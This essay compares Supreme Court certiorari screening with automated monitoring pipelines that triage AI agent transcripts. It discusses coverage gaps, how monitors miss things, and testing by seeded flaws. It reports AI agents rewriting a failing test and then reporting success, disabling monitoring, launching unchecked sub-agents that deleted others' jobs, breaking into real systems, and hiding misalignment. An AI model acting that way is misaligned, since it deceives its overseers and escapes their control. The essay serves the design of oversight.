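# How automated triage limits what human overseers of AI see, with evidence from the US Supreme Court's selection of cases

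## How cases reach the justices and how AI incidents reach human reviewers

Triage means sorting a large number of items so that scarce attention goes to a few of them. AI companies now have to triage the records of their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The companies run tens of thousands of agents at once, and no staff could read all the records, so other AI systems read them first and pick out what a person should look at. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a policy report from the safety organization Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside these companies.

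The US Supreme Court has a smaller version of the same problem. Each year several thousand people and organizations that lost in a lower court ask it to hear their cases. It takes about one in sixty, and law clerks, young lawyers who work for the justices, do the first reading. Political scientists have studied this screening for decades, far longer than anyone has studied AI monitoring. The Court's record can suggest where screening tends to miss things, but applying that to an AI company is an inference, and the record can't show how much the company's own screening misses.

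### One petition's path through the Court

Until 1925, the Supreme Court had to hear many kinds of appeal. The Judiciary Act of that year, which Chief Justice William Howard Taft had campaigned for, gave the justices nearly complete choice over their cases.

A manufacturer that loses a dispute over a federal environmental rule in a court of appeals, the level just below the Supreme Court, can file a petition for certiorari, which asks the Court to hear the case. The Court may refuse without giving reasons. Collins describes the process in *How the justices decide … which cases to decide*, an April 2026 explainer for the legal news site SCOTUSblog. The manufacturer normally has 90 days to file. Its opponent has 30 days to explain why the justices should decline the case, the manufacturer may reply, and outside groups can file "friend of the court" briefs in support. These filings then go to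 the justices' chambers, their personal offices. A good petition tries to show that the legal question matters to many others, and spends little time on the unfairness of the manufacturer's loss. The most reliable way to show that the question matters is to point to a circuit split, a disagreement among the courts of appeals over the same question.

Seven of the nine justices share the work of reading petitions through the cert pool, which dates from 1972. SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10* (2026) lists them as Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Amy Coney Barrett, Ketanji Brown Jackson, Elena Kagan, Brett Kavanaugh, Sonia Sotomayor and Clarence Thomas. The chief justice's chambers distributes the petitions, and one clerk reads the manufacturer's papers for all seven. That clerk writes a pool memo that summarizes each side's arguments and recommends granting or denying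 the petition. The memo goes to all seven chambers, where other clerks review it and the justices may or may not read it themselves.

Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch stay out of the pool, and their own clerks review every petition separately. Alito left the pool in 2008 without explaining why. According to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court for another term* (2026), he does not plan to leave the Court yet, so the seven-to-two split looks likely to last a while longer.

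The pool clerk is typically a year or two out of law school and stays at the Court for a single year. *Law Clerks and Their Influence at the US Supreme Court* (Miller, 2014), a review of the research, reports that each associate justice may hire four clerks and the chief justice five. It also cites a 2006 finding that most clerks wrote at least five pool memos a week. The load has since lightened. If the seven chambers fill all 29 places, last year's volume comes to roughly 140 petitions per clerk, or fewer than three a week.

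Shortly before each conference, the justices' private meeting, the chief justice circulates a "discuss list" of petitions. Any other justice can add to it. If no justice puts the manufacturer's petition on the list, it goes on what insiders call the dead list, and the Court denies it without discussion or a vote. The Court does not publish the dead list.

If the petition makes the discuss list, the nine justices discuss it alone, with no clerks present. Under the "rule of four," four votes are enough to accept a case. For more than a decade, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions we're watching*, the justices have generally granted a case only after "relisting" it (holding it over for another conference). A granted case gets full written briefs, oral argument and an opinion. If the justices deny the petition, the lower court's ruling stands, and the manufacturer will probably never learn why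 they turned it down.

Litigants filed 3,856 cases with the US Supreme Court in the term that opened in October 2024, according to the Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The Court acted on slightly more, because some petitions had carried over from earlier terms. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tabulation, reports how many petitions the Court granted, separating petitioners who paid the filing fee from those who could not afford it and had it waived.

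| 2024 Term | Paid | Fee waived | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 1,329 | 2,527 | 3,856 |
| Petitions considered | 1,369 | 2,652 | 4,021 |
| Granted full review | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Share granted | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Collins gives a slightly higher rate, 1.9%, by dividing the 73 cases argued that term by the number filed, but the Court had accepted some of those 73 the year before. Older descriptions still in circulation give 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and a grant rate of one percent. Those figures were accurate a decade ago, but the grant rate has since risen, mainly because fewer petitions are filed. Most of the decline is in petitions from people who cannot pay. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court sees dramatic decline in appeals from indigent, poor litigants* reports just under half as many of these petitions as six years earlier and about a third as many as two decades ago, for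 reasons that experts have not worked out.

The Supreme Court denies roughly 97 percent of petitions "without joint discussion among the Justices," according to the commentary to its 2023 code of conduct. In *The Supreme Court's Shrunken "Discuss List"*, Hellman, a law professor who has long studied case selection, takes this to be the share that never makes the discuss list. He calculates that the justices discussed about 125 petitions in the 2022 Term, when they granted 60. The same 3 percent of the 2024 Term's petitions comes to about 120, against 68 grants. These estimates are rough because the Court rounded its percentage, and a difference of one percentage point changes the count by about 40. Still, a petition that reaches the conference seems to have a roughly even chance of being granted, compared with one in 59 for a newly filed petition. Nearly all the selection happens before the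 conference, when most justices have at most a clerk's memo in front of them.

### One transcript's path to a reviewer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company asks an AI agent to find out why a program fails its tests and to fix it. After an hour without success, the agent rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, then reports that the fix worked. The order of steps below is simplified, because companies set up their systems differently and publish only some of the details.

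The company first has to log the session. The log yields a transcript of what someone asked the agent to do, what it wrote down as its reasoning, which commands it ran and what it produced. No later stage can recover what the log leaves out, so if the agent ran on a machine without logging, there is nothing to examine.

A monitor, which is another AI system, then reads the transcript. It follows written instructions about what counts as concerning and commonly scores how suspicious the session looks. A score above some threshold produces a flag. Monitors do not read every transcript, because they cost money to run and engineers have to connect them to each place where agents work. The share of all activity that at least one monitor examines is the pipeline's coverage.

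Monitors raise far too many flags for people to review, so most companies first reduce the number with one or more automated steps, which can be called a second-stage filter. Another model may reread the session and discard the flag as a false alarm, group it with forty similar flags and keep one example, or summarize several hundred pages in a paragraph. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, people read a small weekly selection of sessions that remains after automated filtering and AI summarization.

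If no earlier stage filters out the altered test, the pipeline escalates it to a human reviewer's queue. The reviewer probably starts from the summary and may open the full transcript. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent cheated, misunderstood a badly written task, or did something odd but permitted. Somebody then has to decide how to respond. They might restore the test, remove the agent's permission to edit tests, or search for the same behavior in other sessions, but in many cases the right response will be to do nothing.

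In both AI triage and the Court's selection of cases, a delegate reads the original, summarizes it, and passes a few items up to someone with the power to act. But the Court formally denies every petition on the dead list, and the petitioner is told. An unflagged transcript stays in storage with a low score or none, and no one has made a decision that could later be questioned.

### Recall, precision and base rate

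A made-up example introduces the terms for describing losses. Agents produce 10,000 transcripts in a week, and 20 of them are truly concerning. The base rate, the share of all transcripts that are concerning, is 0.2%. The monitor examines 9,000 transcripts, so coverage is 90%, and these include 18 of the 20 concerning ones. It flags 100 transcripts, 15 of which are truly concerning.

Recall is the share of truly concerning items that a stage passes on. The monitor received 18 and passed on 15, a recall of 83%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly concerning, here 15 out of 100. This low precision comes from the low base rate rather than poor work by the monitor, which raised false alarms on only 85 of the 8,982 harmless transcripts it read, fewer than one in a hundred. When concerning items are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than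 correct flags, which is why a second-stage filter exists.

Suppose the filter sends the reviewer 20 of the 100 flagged transcripts. Nine of those sent are truly concerning, and the reviewer recognizes 8. The week looks like a success to the reviewer, because nearly half the items in the queue were real problems and the reviewer caught almost all of them. But end-to-end recall, the share of all concerning transcripts that a person recognizes as concerning, is 40%, or 8 of the 20 concerning transcripts. The filter did not send the reviewer 11 of the 12 that were missed.

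The same example illustrates agenda-setting power, political scientists' term for influence over outcomes that comes from deciding what the decision-maker considers. Suppose the six concerning transcripts that the filter discarded all show agents rewriting tests, because the filter's instructions class that as ordinary clumsiness. The reviewer would see no cases of it and could honestly report that the company's agents do not tamper with tests. Whoever wrote the instructions would have determined that conclusion, probably without realizing it. A pipeline has a blind spot when it misses a kind of item systematically rather than by chance. Recall figures do not reveal a blind spot unless someone breaks them down by kind of item.

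Liu and Kastellec (2022) argue in *The Revolving Door in Judicial Politics* that a search for outside influence on the Supreme Court should start from all the cases the justices could have heard, because they hear so few of them. Most research on what sways the justices starts instead from the cases they heard.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of how a person can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

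The model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. Neither knows which at first, but each can spend effort investigating. The superior learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's suggestion, because a blind pick is dangerous and their interests partly overlap. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the superior keeps the right to decide. If a justice studied 5% of petitions closely enough to form her own view, and the pool clerk studied all of them, the clerk would have real authority over the other 95%.

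How much the superior loses by rubber-stamping depends on α, the chance that the subordinate's favorite project is also the best one for her. If *B* is the value to her of her best project, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, not counting her own effort. She loses very little when α is near one but a lot when it is low, and she can't easily notice the loss because noticing would take the effort she has saved. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior with too many decisions learns less about each, which shifts real authority to her subordinates. In their model, a subordinate also puts in less effort when the superior checks closely, because he expects to be overruled. That presumably applies to clerks more than to software.

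None of this requires a clerk to be disloyal. Miller describes how scholars disagree about what should count as clerk influence, and some would count only a clerk who talks a justice out of her own preference. Real authority is broader, because a clerk has it even over petitions where the justice would have agreed with the clerk had she read them.

Justices know about the problem. SCOTUSblog quotes the late Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who promised to do her own homework whenever she thought a case might deserve review and "not rely solely on a pool memorandum." This sensible rule applies only once a justice thinks a case might deserve review, and for most petitions that idea most likely comes from the memo.

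The gap is wider for a reviewer of AI incidents. *E* is zero for any transcript that the pipeline never escalates. The reviewer does not even formally approve the result, as a justice does when the Court denies everything on the dead list. A company can truthfully state that people make every decision about AI incidents while its monitors and filters hold nearly all the real authority over which incidents reach those people.

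### Where the comparison is weak

A trained lawyer reads every petition that reaches the Court. Usually at least three do, one for the pool and one each for Alito and Gorsuch. A clerk who notices something that fits none of the usual categories can mention it in the memo. In an AI company, no person has read the overwhelming majority of transcripts. The monitors are often copies of one model, so they will tend to miss the same things, whereas several dozen clerks have different weaknesses. Research on clerks concerns human screeners, and how far software makes the same errors is an open question.

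Petitioners also have every reason to make their cases look important, and a skilled advocate seems to help. Liu and Kastellec estimate that the Court grants 15 to 17 percent of petitions written by former Supreme Court clerks, against 5 to 7 percent of those by roughly comparable lawyers, though they warn that former clerks may pick more promising cases. No one argues for the importance of an AI agent's transcript, and the agent may even have reason to make it look dull. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models are getting better at hiding misaligned behavior and at recognizing tests. In this respect, the Court's experience probably makes screening look safer than it is in an AI pipeline.

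Fee-waived petitions, which often come from people without lawyers, are the Court's closest equivalent to an item without an advocate. The Court took 4 of 2,652. Those petitions may have been weak, or screeners may have expected them to be, and the totals aren't enough to tell which. Collins mentions that SCOTUSblog drops such petitions at the start when compiling its own list of petitions to watch, because the Court so rarely hears them. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means the list will miss the few that the Court does hear.

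A miss also usually does less harm at the Court. If the courts of appeals disagree about what a statute means, turning down one petition does not end the disagreement. The first litigant has lost for good, but sooner or later another will raise the same question. Some AI incidents also recur. An agent that rewrites tests will do it again, and even a monitor that catches only 30% of such cases has about a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten, provided that its misses are independent. If the misses come from a blind spot, the monitor will miss all ten. Other incidents, such as a stolen password or a sabotaged training run, may happen only once and leave nothing to catch later, so a miss rate that the legal system can tolerate would be reckless for them.

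The hardest difference to get around is that there is no outside standard for which petitions deserved a grant. The US Code's *Rule 10. Considerations Governing Review on Certiorari* (2002) makes review a matter of the Court's discretion and calls its own criteria "neither controlling nor fully measuring" that discretion. Correcting lower courts' mistakes is not the Court's main job, so even a petitioner plainly wronged by a lower court has no claim to a hearing. A denial is therefore not plainly an error, and recall at the Court, strictly speaking, has no definition. Researchers can measure how often justices followed a memo, or whether one kind of petitioner fares better than another, but they cannot count the good cases that the screening lost.

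In this respect AI pipelines are easier to study. People will disagree about what counts as concerning, but once they settle on a definition, a patient investigator can usually establish whether an agent rewrote a test. A company can also run a seeded test by putting a known bad transcript into the pipeline and checking whether it reaches a human reviewer, whereas nobody can test the Supreme Court this way with a fake petition.

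The evidence from the Court is also old. Clerks sign confidentiality agreements, and Miller reports that most think the duty lasts beyond their year of service. Outsiders see pool memos only when a justice's private papers become public. Most of the data on clerks come from the papers of Justice Harry Blackmun, who kept his pool memos and his notes on them. He retired in 1994, so the record stops in the early 1990s. The Court has changed since then. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote, in books from 1987 and 2001 that Hellman quotes, that the justices discussed 15 to 30 of every hundred petitions, but they now discuss about three.

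## Mapping the pipeline and counting what is lost at each stage

The first step in designing or judging a triage pipeline is to list every place where agents run. At an AI company, the list might include the coding tools most employees use, scripts that call a model directly, training runs, safety evaluations, contractors' platforms and outside testers with early access. For each of these, someone counts how many transcripts the agents produced in a given week, how many the company logged, how many a monitor read and how many it flagged. They then count how many flags passed the second-stage filter, how many transcripts a person opened and how many that person judged concerning. People usually call this map a funnel because the numbers shrink at every stage.

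All the counts need the same unit. Companies count transcripts, completions (a model's output at a single step) or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One long session can contain hundreds of completions, so a monitor may read some part of most sessions but only a small share of completions. It also helps to count items both when they leave one stage and when they reach the next. If a monitor flags 400 transcripts and the filter receives 370, 30 were lost in between without anyone deciding to drop them.

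### Published counts from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for part of its pipeline. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, according to its September 2026 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From these two figures, Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. According to its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

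| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Total (inferred) | 50–100 million | |
| Flagged by a monitor | about 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Read by a person | about 50 | 0.05% |

A person therefore reads about one transcript in every one to two million. The figures are only loosely comparable, though, because the 50 comes from a document that covers events up to mid-July, while the flag count comes from September, after Anthropic had extended its monitoring to more kinds of agent use. The top figure is even less reliable. Pistillo and colleagues had to estimate it from the flags, which cover only the company's most-used internal platform, so it leaves out agents that ran elsewhere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk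 Report*, but they worked only from the report, without logs to check it against.

If nearly all of the 100,000 flags are false alarms, a good filter should discard nearly all of them, so a steep drop between stages does not by itself show that the pipeline loses many true positives. The blogger thezvi describes Anthropic's reported results for each stage in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. The monitors did well, and the second-stage filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but the filter also discarded many true positives, and in two cases most of them.

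If live traffic behaves like those tests, a 185-fold cut would turn 100,000 mostly false flags into roughly 540, more than ten times the 50 that people read. Another step would then have to pick those 50, presumably the tool that summarizes transcripts and shows researchers the most concerning actions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not extensively tested that step or the human review that follows it.

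In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Its monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories (transcripts), and about 1,000 of them, between 0.001% and 0.01%, had produced alerts of moderate severity. Anthropic counted raw flags, while OpenAI counted only alerts that reached a certain severity, so comparing their rates doesn't show whose agents behave better.

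OpenAI's alerts are closer in number to the transcripts that people read at Anthropic. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, and people at Anthropic read 50, although Anthropic's agents seem to produce far more transcripts. The similarity may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if how much reaches human reviewers depends more on the size of the review team than on the amount of trouble.

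By October 2026 the path at OpenAI had more steps, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response. The first is a set of activation probes, which examine a model's internal signals instead of its text. Then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. A funnel for this system would need a count at each layer, since an item could drop out at any of them.

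### Traffic that monitors seldom or never read

It makes sense to check where monitors run before asking how good they are. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) follows this order in its list of six claims that outside evaluators should test at AI companies. The first claim is that monitors run in every setting where a company uses its own agents, and the second is that they would detect a rogue agent.

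Anthropic's monitoring coverage in mid-July 2026 varied greatly with the kind of traffic. The company ran two offline monitors, which, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains, review an agent's actions afterwards rather than intercepting them. One monitor read only completions, while the other also read the prompts, meaning the instructions and earlier material the agent was responding to. The rates below are from the August report, as quoted by thezvi. "Extended thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning first, and a "tool call" is a step in which an agent does something, such as running a command.

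| Kind of internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking, most common agent software | Completions | All |
| Other extended thinking with signs of tool use | Completions | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, most common coding agents | Prompts and completions | 25% |
| Other traffic from programs, with signs of tool use | Prompts and completions | 0.2% |
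| All traffic | Prompts and completions | 0.02%, inconsistently |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flagged | Prompts and completions | All |

The monitors did not cover some employees or some non-coding uses. Anthropic logged most of the excluded non-coding traffic, so it could at least review that traffic later.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same document, adds that roughly half the tokens from agent software reached the second monitor at some point. This is more than the 25% in the table, probably in part because each prompt carries earlier parts of the session with it. A monitor that reads one late step also reads much of what came before.

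At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the later stages can find only about one concerning item in 500, even if the monitor, the filter and the reviewers never make a mistake. A sample this small can still show how common something is. If agents misbehaved in 1% of ten million transcripts, it would contain about 200 examples. But it would almost certainly miss something that happened only twice.

Several of the serious incidents of 2026 were rare events of this kind. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It had removed the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In ten runs the models acted against real targets, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened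 on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that is right and each run counts as one item, a monitor had about a 2% chance of reading any of the ten.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not give a rate for this traffic, but it acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. In three other cases, Claude models had broken into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 past runs, a search it began only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search of stored transcripts took until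 August to find another incident, which had occurred in January.

In another incident, Anthropic had no transcripts to review. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were not monitored either. The incident came to light only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, as ai.rud.is notes, cannot confirm this without a record. A mistake or deliberate act that caused no visible damage would probably have gone unnoticed.

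Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. OpenAI said in March that it already monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, the unmonitored 0.1% amounts to tens of thousands, many times the number that produced alerts. These trajectories also probably differ from the monitored ones, because people tend to build custom setups for unusual work.

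Agents can create gaps in coverage too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to turn off monitoring in its own system. A company would then be badly wrong to treat its unread traffic as a random sample, since an agent with something to hide has a reason to keep its activity unread.

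### A setting that switched off both blocking and flags

Anthropic did not know about its largest gap for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors from outside vendors used its human feedback platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. They had around 133 million exchanges without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The setting turned off the logging of flags as well as the blocking, so no suspicious exchange went to a reviewer and nobody had a reason to open the saved transcripts.

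Either failure alone would have been easier to notice. If the blocking had failed but the logging had worked, flags would have kept arriving, and a reviewer might have asked why the conversations had continued. If the logging had failed but the blocking had worked, some contractors would have been blocked and perhaps mentioned it. With both off, the platform would have looked free of problems.

In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time filters among the protections on its most capable models. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." The company later admitted that the report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it raised the February rating to low. A map drawn from the intended design can easily contain this kind of error, because the design includes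 the filter even if nobody has switched it on.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to try to get past the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

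The harm was therefore probably small, but the episode shows the value of counting flags separately for each source of traffic. The later review marked the equivalent of about 25 transcripts a week. If the original filters would have flagged transcripts at a similar rate, a weekly count of zero for the contractor platforms would have stood out. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely.

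A petition to the Supreme Court can't disappear in this way, because the Court logs every petition and at least one clerk reads it. Loss begins only when a clerk judges the petition's contents. Research on clerks can therefore suggest what might go wrong when a monitor reads a transcript, but it doesn't help with transcripts that no monitor reads, where several of Anthropic's known incidents took place.

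### Multiplying the stages

Once each stage has a number, the loss across the whole pipeline is a matter of multiplication:

End-to-end recall = coverage × monitor recall × filter recall × reviewer recall

Each stage's recall has to be measured only on the concerning items that reached that stage. Suppose that monitors read 90% of concerning transcripts and flag 90% of those they read, the filter passes on half of the concerning transcripts that were flagged, and reviewers recognize 80% of those they receive. Out of 1,000 concerning transcripts, monitors read 900 and flag 810, the filter passes on 405, and reviewers recognize 324. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.32, so the pipeline misses about two-thirds of concerning transcripts even though three of its four stages have recall of at least 80%.

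The formula also helps to decide where to spend effort. Improving the monitor from 90% to 99%, which might be very hard, raises the end-to-end figure only from 0.32 to 0.36, while improving the filter from 50% to 70% raises it to 0.45. The end-to-end figure can never exceed the rate of the weakest stage, and if any stage is at zero, as the recording of flags was on the contractor platforms, improving the others makes no difference.

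Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate describes the items that actually reach that stage. In practice, different teams tend to measure the stages at different times on different test sets, so the product can be far too high or far too low. Suppose that half of all incidents are rewritten tests and half are copied passwords. The monitor and the filter each catch 50% on average, but each is good at catching the type that the other tends to miss.

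| Kind of incident | Monitor recall | Filter recall | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten tests | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Copied passwords | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, nearly three times the true figure. If both stages are instead good at catching rewritten tests and bad at catching copied passwords, the true figure is 41%, and multiplying the averages gives too low an answer. But that 41% averages a recall of 81% for rewritten tests and 1% for copied passwords, so the pipeline still misses almost all copied passwords.

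Coverage has the same problem. Companies report the share of all activity that monitors read, but the formula uses the share of concerning activity that they read. The two are equal only if concerning items are equally common in read and unread traffic. If the unread 10% of traffic contains half of the concerning items, coverage in the formula is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and end-to-end recall in the earlier example falls from 0.32 to 0.18. The incidents on Anthropic's thinly sampled and unlogged traffic make such an uneven spread plausible, but they are too few to measure it.

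Published rates may also be measured against different standards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after responding, to find users with harmful aims. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is not the monitor recall in the formula, because it measures agreement with another classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations.

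If the stronger classifier finds 70% of harmful conversations (an invented figure) and raises few enough false alarms to ignore, the true recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from about 55%, if it catches none of the conversations the classifier missed, to about 85%, if it catches all of them. Self-assessment evidently catches some, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

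Companies know least about the last factor, the share of flagged problems that human reviewers recognize. Anthropic gives a reason not to assume that this share is close to one. When automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use too long. Those reviewers were judging training tasks, not transcripts of agents at work, so their error rate may not carry over. But people who have seen hundreds of false alarms could well make the same mistake with a transcript.

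Following the same items through the whole pipeline avoids these problems. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws across all of a company's agent activity, including the parts that monitors do not cover, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This test measures end-to-end recall directly, without multiplying figures from separate stages. The researchers found no public test of the human reviewers downstream of the monitors at Anthropic or OpenAI. Without one, outsiders cannot calculate either company's end-to-end recall from its published figures.

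## Writing the criteria for escalation

Once a company knows where its agents run and how many transcripts pass each stage, it has to tell its monitors and filters what to look for. Usually someone writes and describes a list of categories, such as tampering with tests or copying passwords. A monitor can read a whole transcript that no person ever sees, because what the agent did fits none of the categories or fits one that nobody reviews.

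### The Supreme Court's written criteria

Rule 10 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) lists the main reasons for hearing a case. The first is a conflict over the same important question, either between federal appeals courts or involving a state's highest court. The Court may also take a case when a lower court has contradicted one of its decisions, has decided an important question of federal law that the justices should settle, or has strayed far from normal procedure. The rule uses the word "important" five times without defining it.

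Under the last sentence of Rule 10, the Court rarely grants a petition whose only complaint is that a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a rule it had stated correctly. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Selection of Petitions in Forma Pauperis* (Watson, 2004) quotes Chief Justice Taft's 1925 defense of this approach. Taft thought that a trial and one appeal protected each litigant well enough, and that the Supreme Court should spend its time on principles of wide public interest.

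An AI company might reasonably make a similar choice and tell its monitors to ignore ordinary mistakes, because agents make so many of them. But the courts of appeals exist partly to correct ordinary legal mistakes, and ignoring agents' mistakes is only safe if somebody corrects those too. The monitor must also be able to tell a mistake from misconduct, which is often a judgment a human reviewer should make.

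Publishing criteria also encourages people to copy their wording. Watson describes Luna, a petitioner without a lawyer, who copied the language of Rule 10 almost word for word to argue that his complaint about heroin evidence raised an important unsettled question. The Court turned him down. In *Mincey v. Arizona*, police had occupied a man's apartment for four days and searched it without a warrant. The state argued that the facts were too odd to matter nationally, but the Court took the case.

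In *The Discuss List* (1990), Caldeira and Wright examined 1,771 paid petitions from the Court's 1982 Term. More than 60% claimed a conflict between courts, but law review editors who checked found a real one in only 106 (6%), so a claim alone was weak evidence of a conflict. The screening separated real conflicts from claimed ones fairly well, as the justices discussed 83% of the petitions that had a conflict and 30% of those that claimed one. Even so, 18 of the 106 never made the discuss list, though some of them may have had other defects.

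An agent's account of its own work deserves the same caution as a petitioner's. A monitor that relies on the agent's final report may accept "repaired an unreliable test" as a description of rewriting a test that failed. Criteria based on the agent's actions, such as editing a test after it failed, are harder to satisfy or avoid through wording.

### Cue theory

A clerk with a stack of petitions can't research every claim in them. In 1963, Tanenhaus and colleagues hypothesized that the justices look for a few quick cues and discard a petition without further study if it has none, an idea that became known as cue theory. They identified three cues: the federal government is asking for review, judges or courts disagreed earlier in the case, or the case concerns civil liberties.

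*SCOTUS on Cert* (Wallander, 2014) reviews later tests of the theory, which gave mixed results. Ulmer and colleagues tested it on different data in 1972 and confirmed only the cue about the federal government. Songer objected in 1979 that justices also weigh the policy consequences of taking a case. Teger and Kosinski argued in 1980 that a cue works only as long as the justices care about the issue behind it. The theory may not apply well to other courts either. In *Case Selection in the Georgia and Illinois Supreme Courts*, Flango found it the least useful of three explanations for how those two courts chose cases.

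The 1982 figures may explain why the 1972 test found so little. Ulmer and colleagues looked only at petitions already on the discuss list, while Caldeira and Wright also looked at which petitions reached it. After they accounted for a petition's other features, disagreement in the lower courts and a civil liberties issue each made discussion more likely, but neither clearly affected which of the discussed petitions the Court granted. A study that begins with the discuss list would therefore miss most of these cues' effect.

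The table gives the raw shares from the 1982 Term, before any such adjustment.

| Feature of the petition | Discussed, with / without it | Granted, with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government is the petitioner | 92% / 24% | 80% / 6% |
| Real conflict between courts | 83% / 22% | 69% / 4% |
| One outside brief in support | 66% / 24% | 30% / 7% |
| Dissent in the lower court | 52% / 23% | 20% / 6% |
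| One lower court reversed another | 47% / 19% | 17% / 5% |
| Lower court ruled in a liberal direction | 45% / 14% | 16% / 3% |
| Petitioner claims a conflict | 30% / 16% | 10% / 3% |
| Civil liberties issue | 27% / 25% | 8% / 8% |

A petition without these signals loses most of its chance of being granted before the justices discuss it. Caldeira and Wright think the Court can use easily obtained but unreliable signals at this stage, because a weak petition that gets onto the list takes up only a little discussion. But a strong petition left off the list normally gets no second look. They quote a remark from 1984 that the process does more to find flaws in promising cases than to uncover those "hidden by weak advocacy." The reason given is that the people who recommended a bad grant are embarrassed for months, while nobody has to answer for an overlooked good petition. The incentives in an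 AI company are probably similar, since reviewers complain about false alarms but can't complain about transcripts they never received.

People who cannot pay the filing fee seem to lose the most. Watson compared paid and fee-waived petitions from the 1976 to 1985 Terms and found that the fee-waived ones had fewer of most cues. Cues also mattered more for fee-waived petitions, because a cue raised a petition's chances by more where cues were rare. Fee-waived petitions did worse than paid ones with the same cues, although this gap was no longer statistically significant once Watson allowed the cues' effects to differ between the two groups.

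None of this proves that clerks and justices use the cues, because petitions with cues, like those by former clerks, may have been stronger to begin with. Provine, who studied the papers of Justice Harold Burton, found many petitions with cues on the dead list and concluded that the Court did not follow a fixed set of signals. Watson replies that people can rely on a shortcut without following it every time, and takes the stronger effect of cues among fee-waived petitions as evidence that cues carry information. Watson's reading seems more plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

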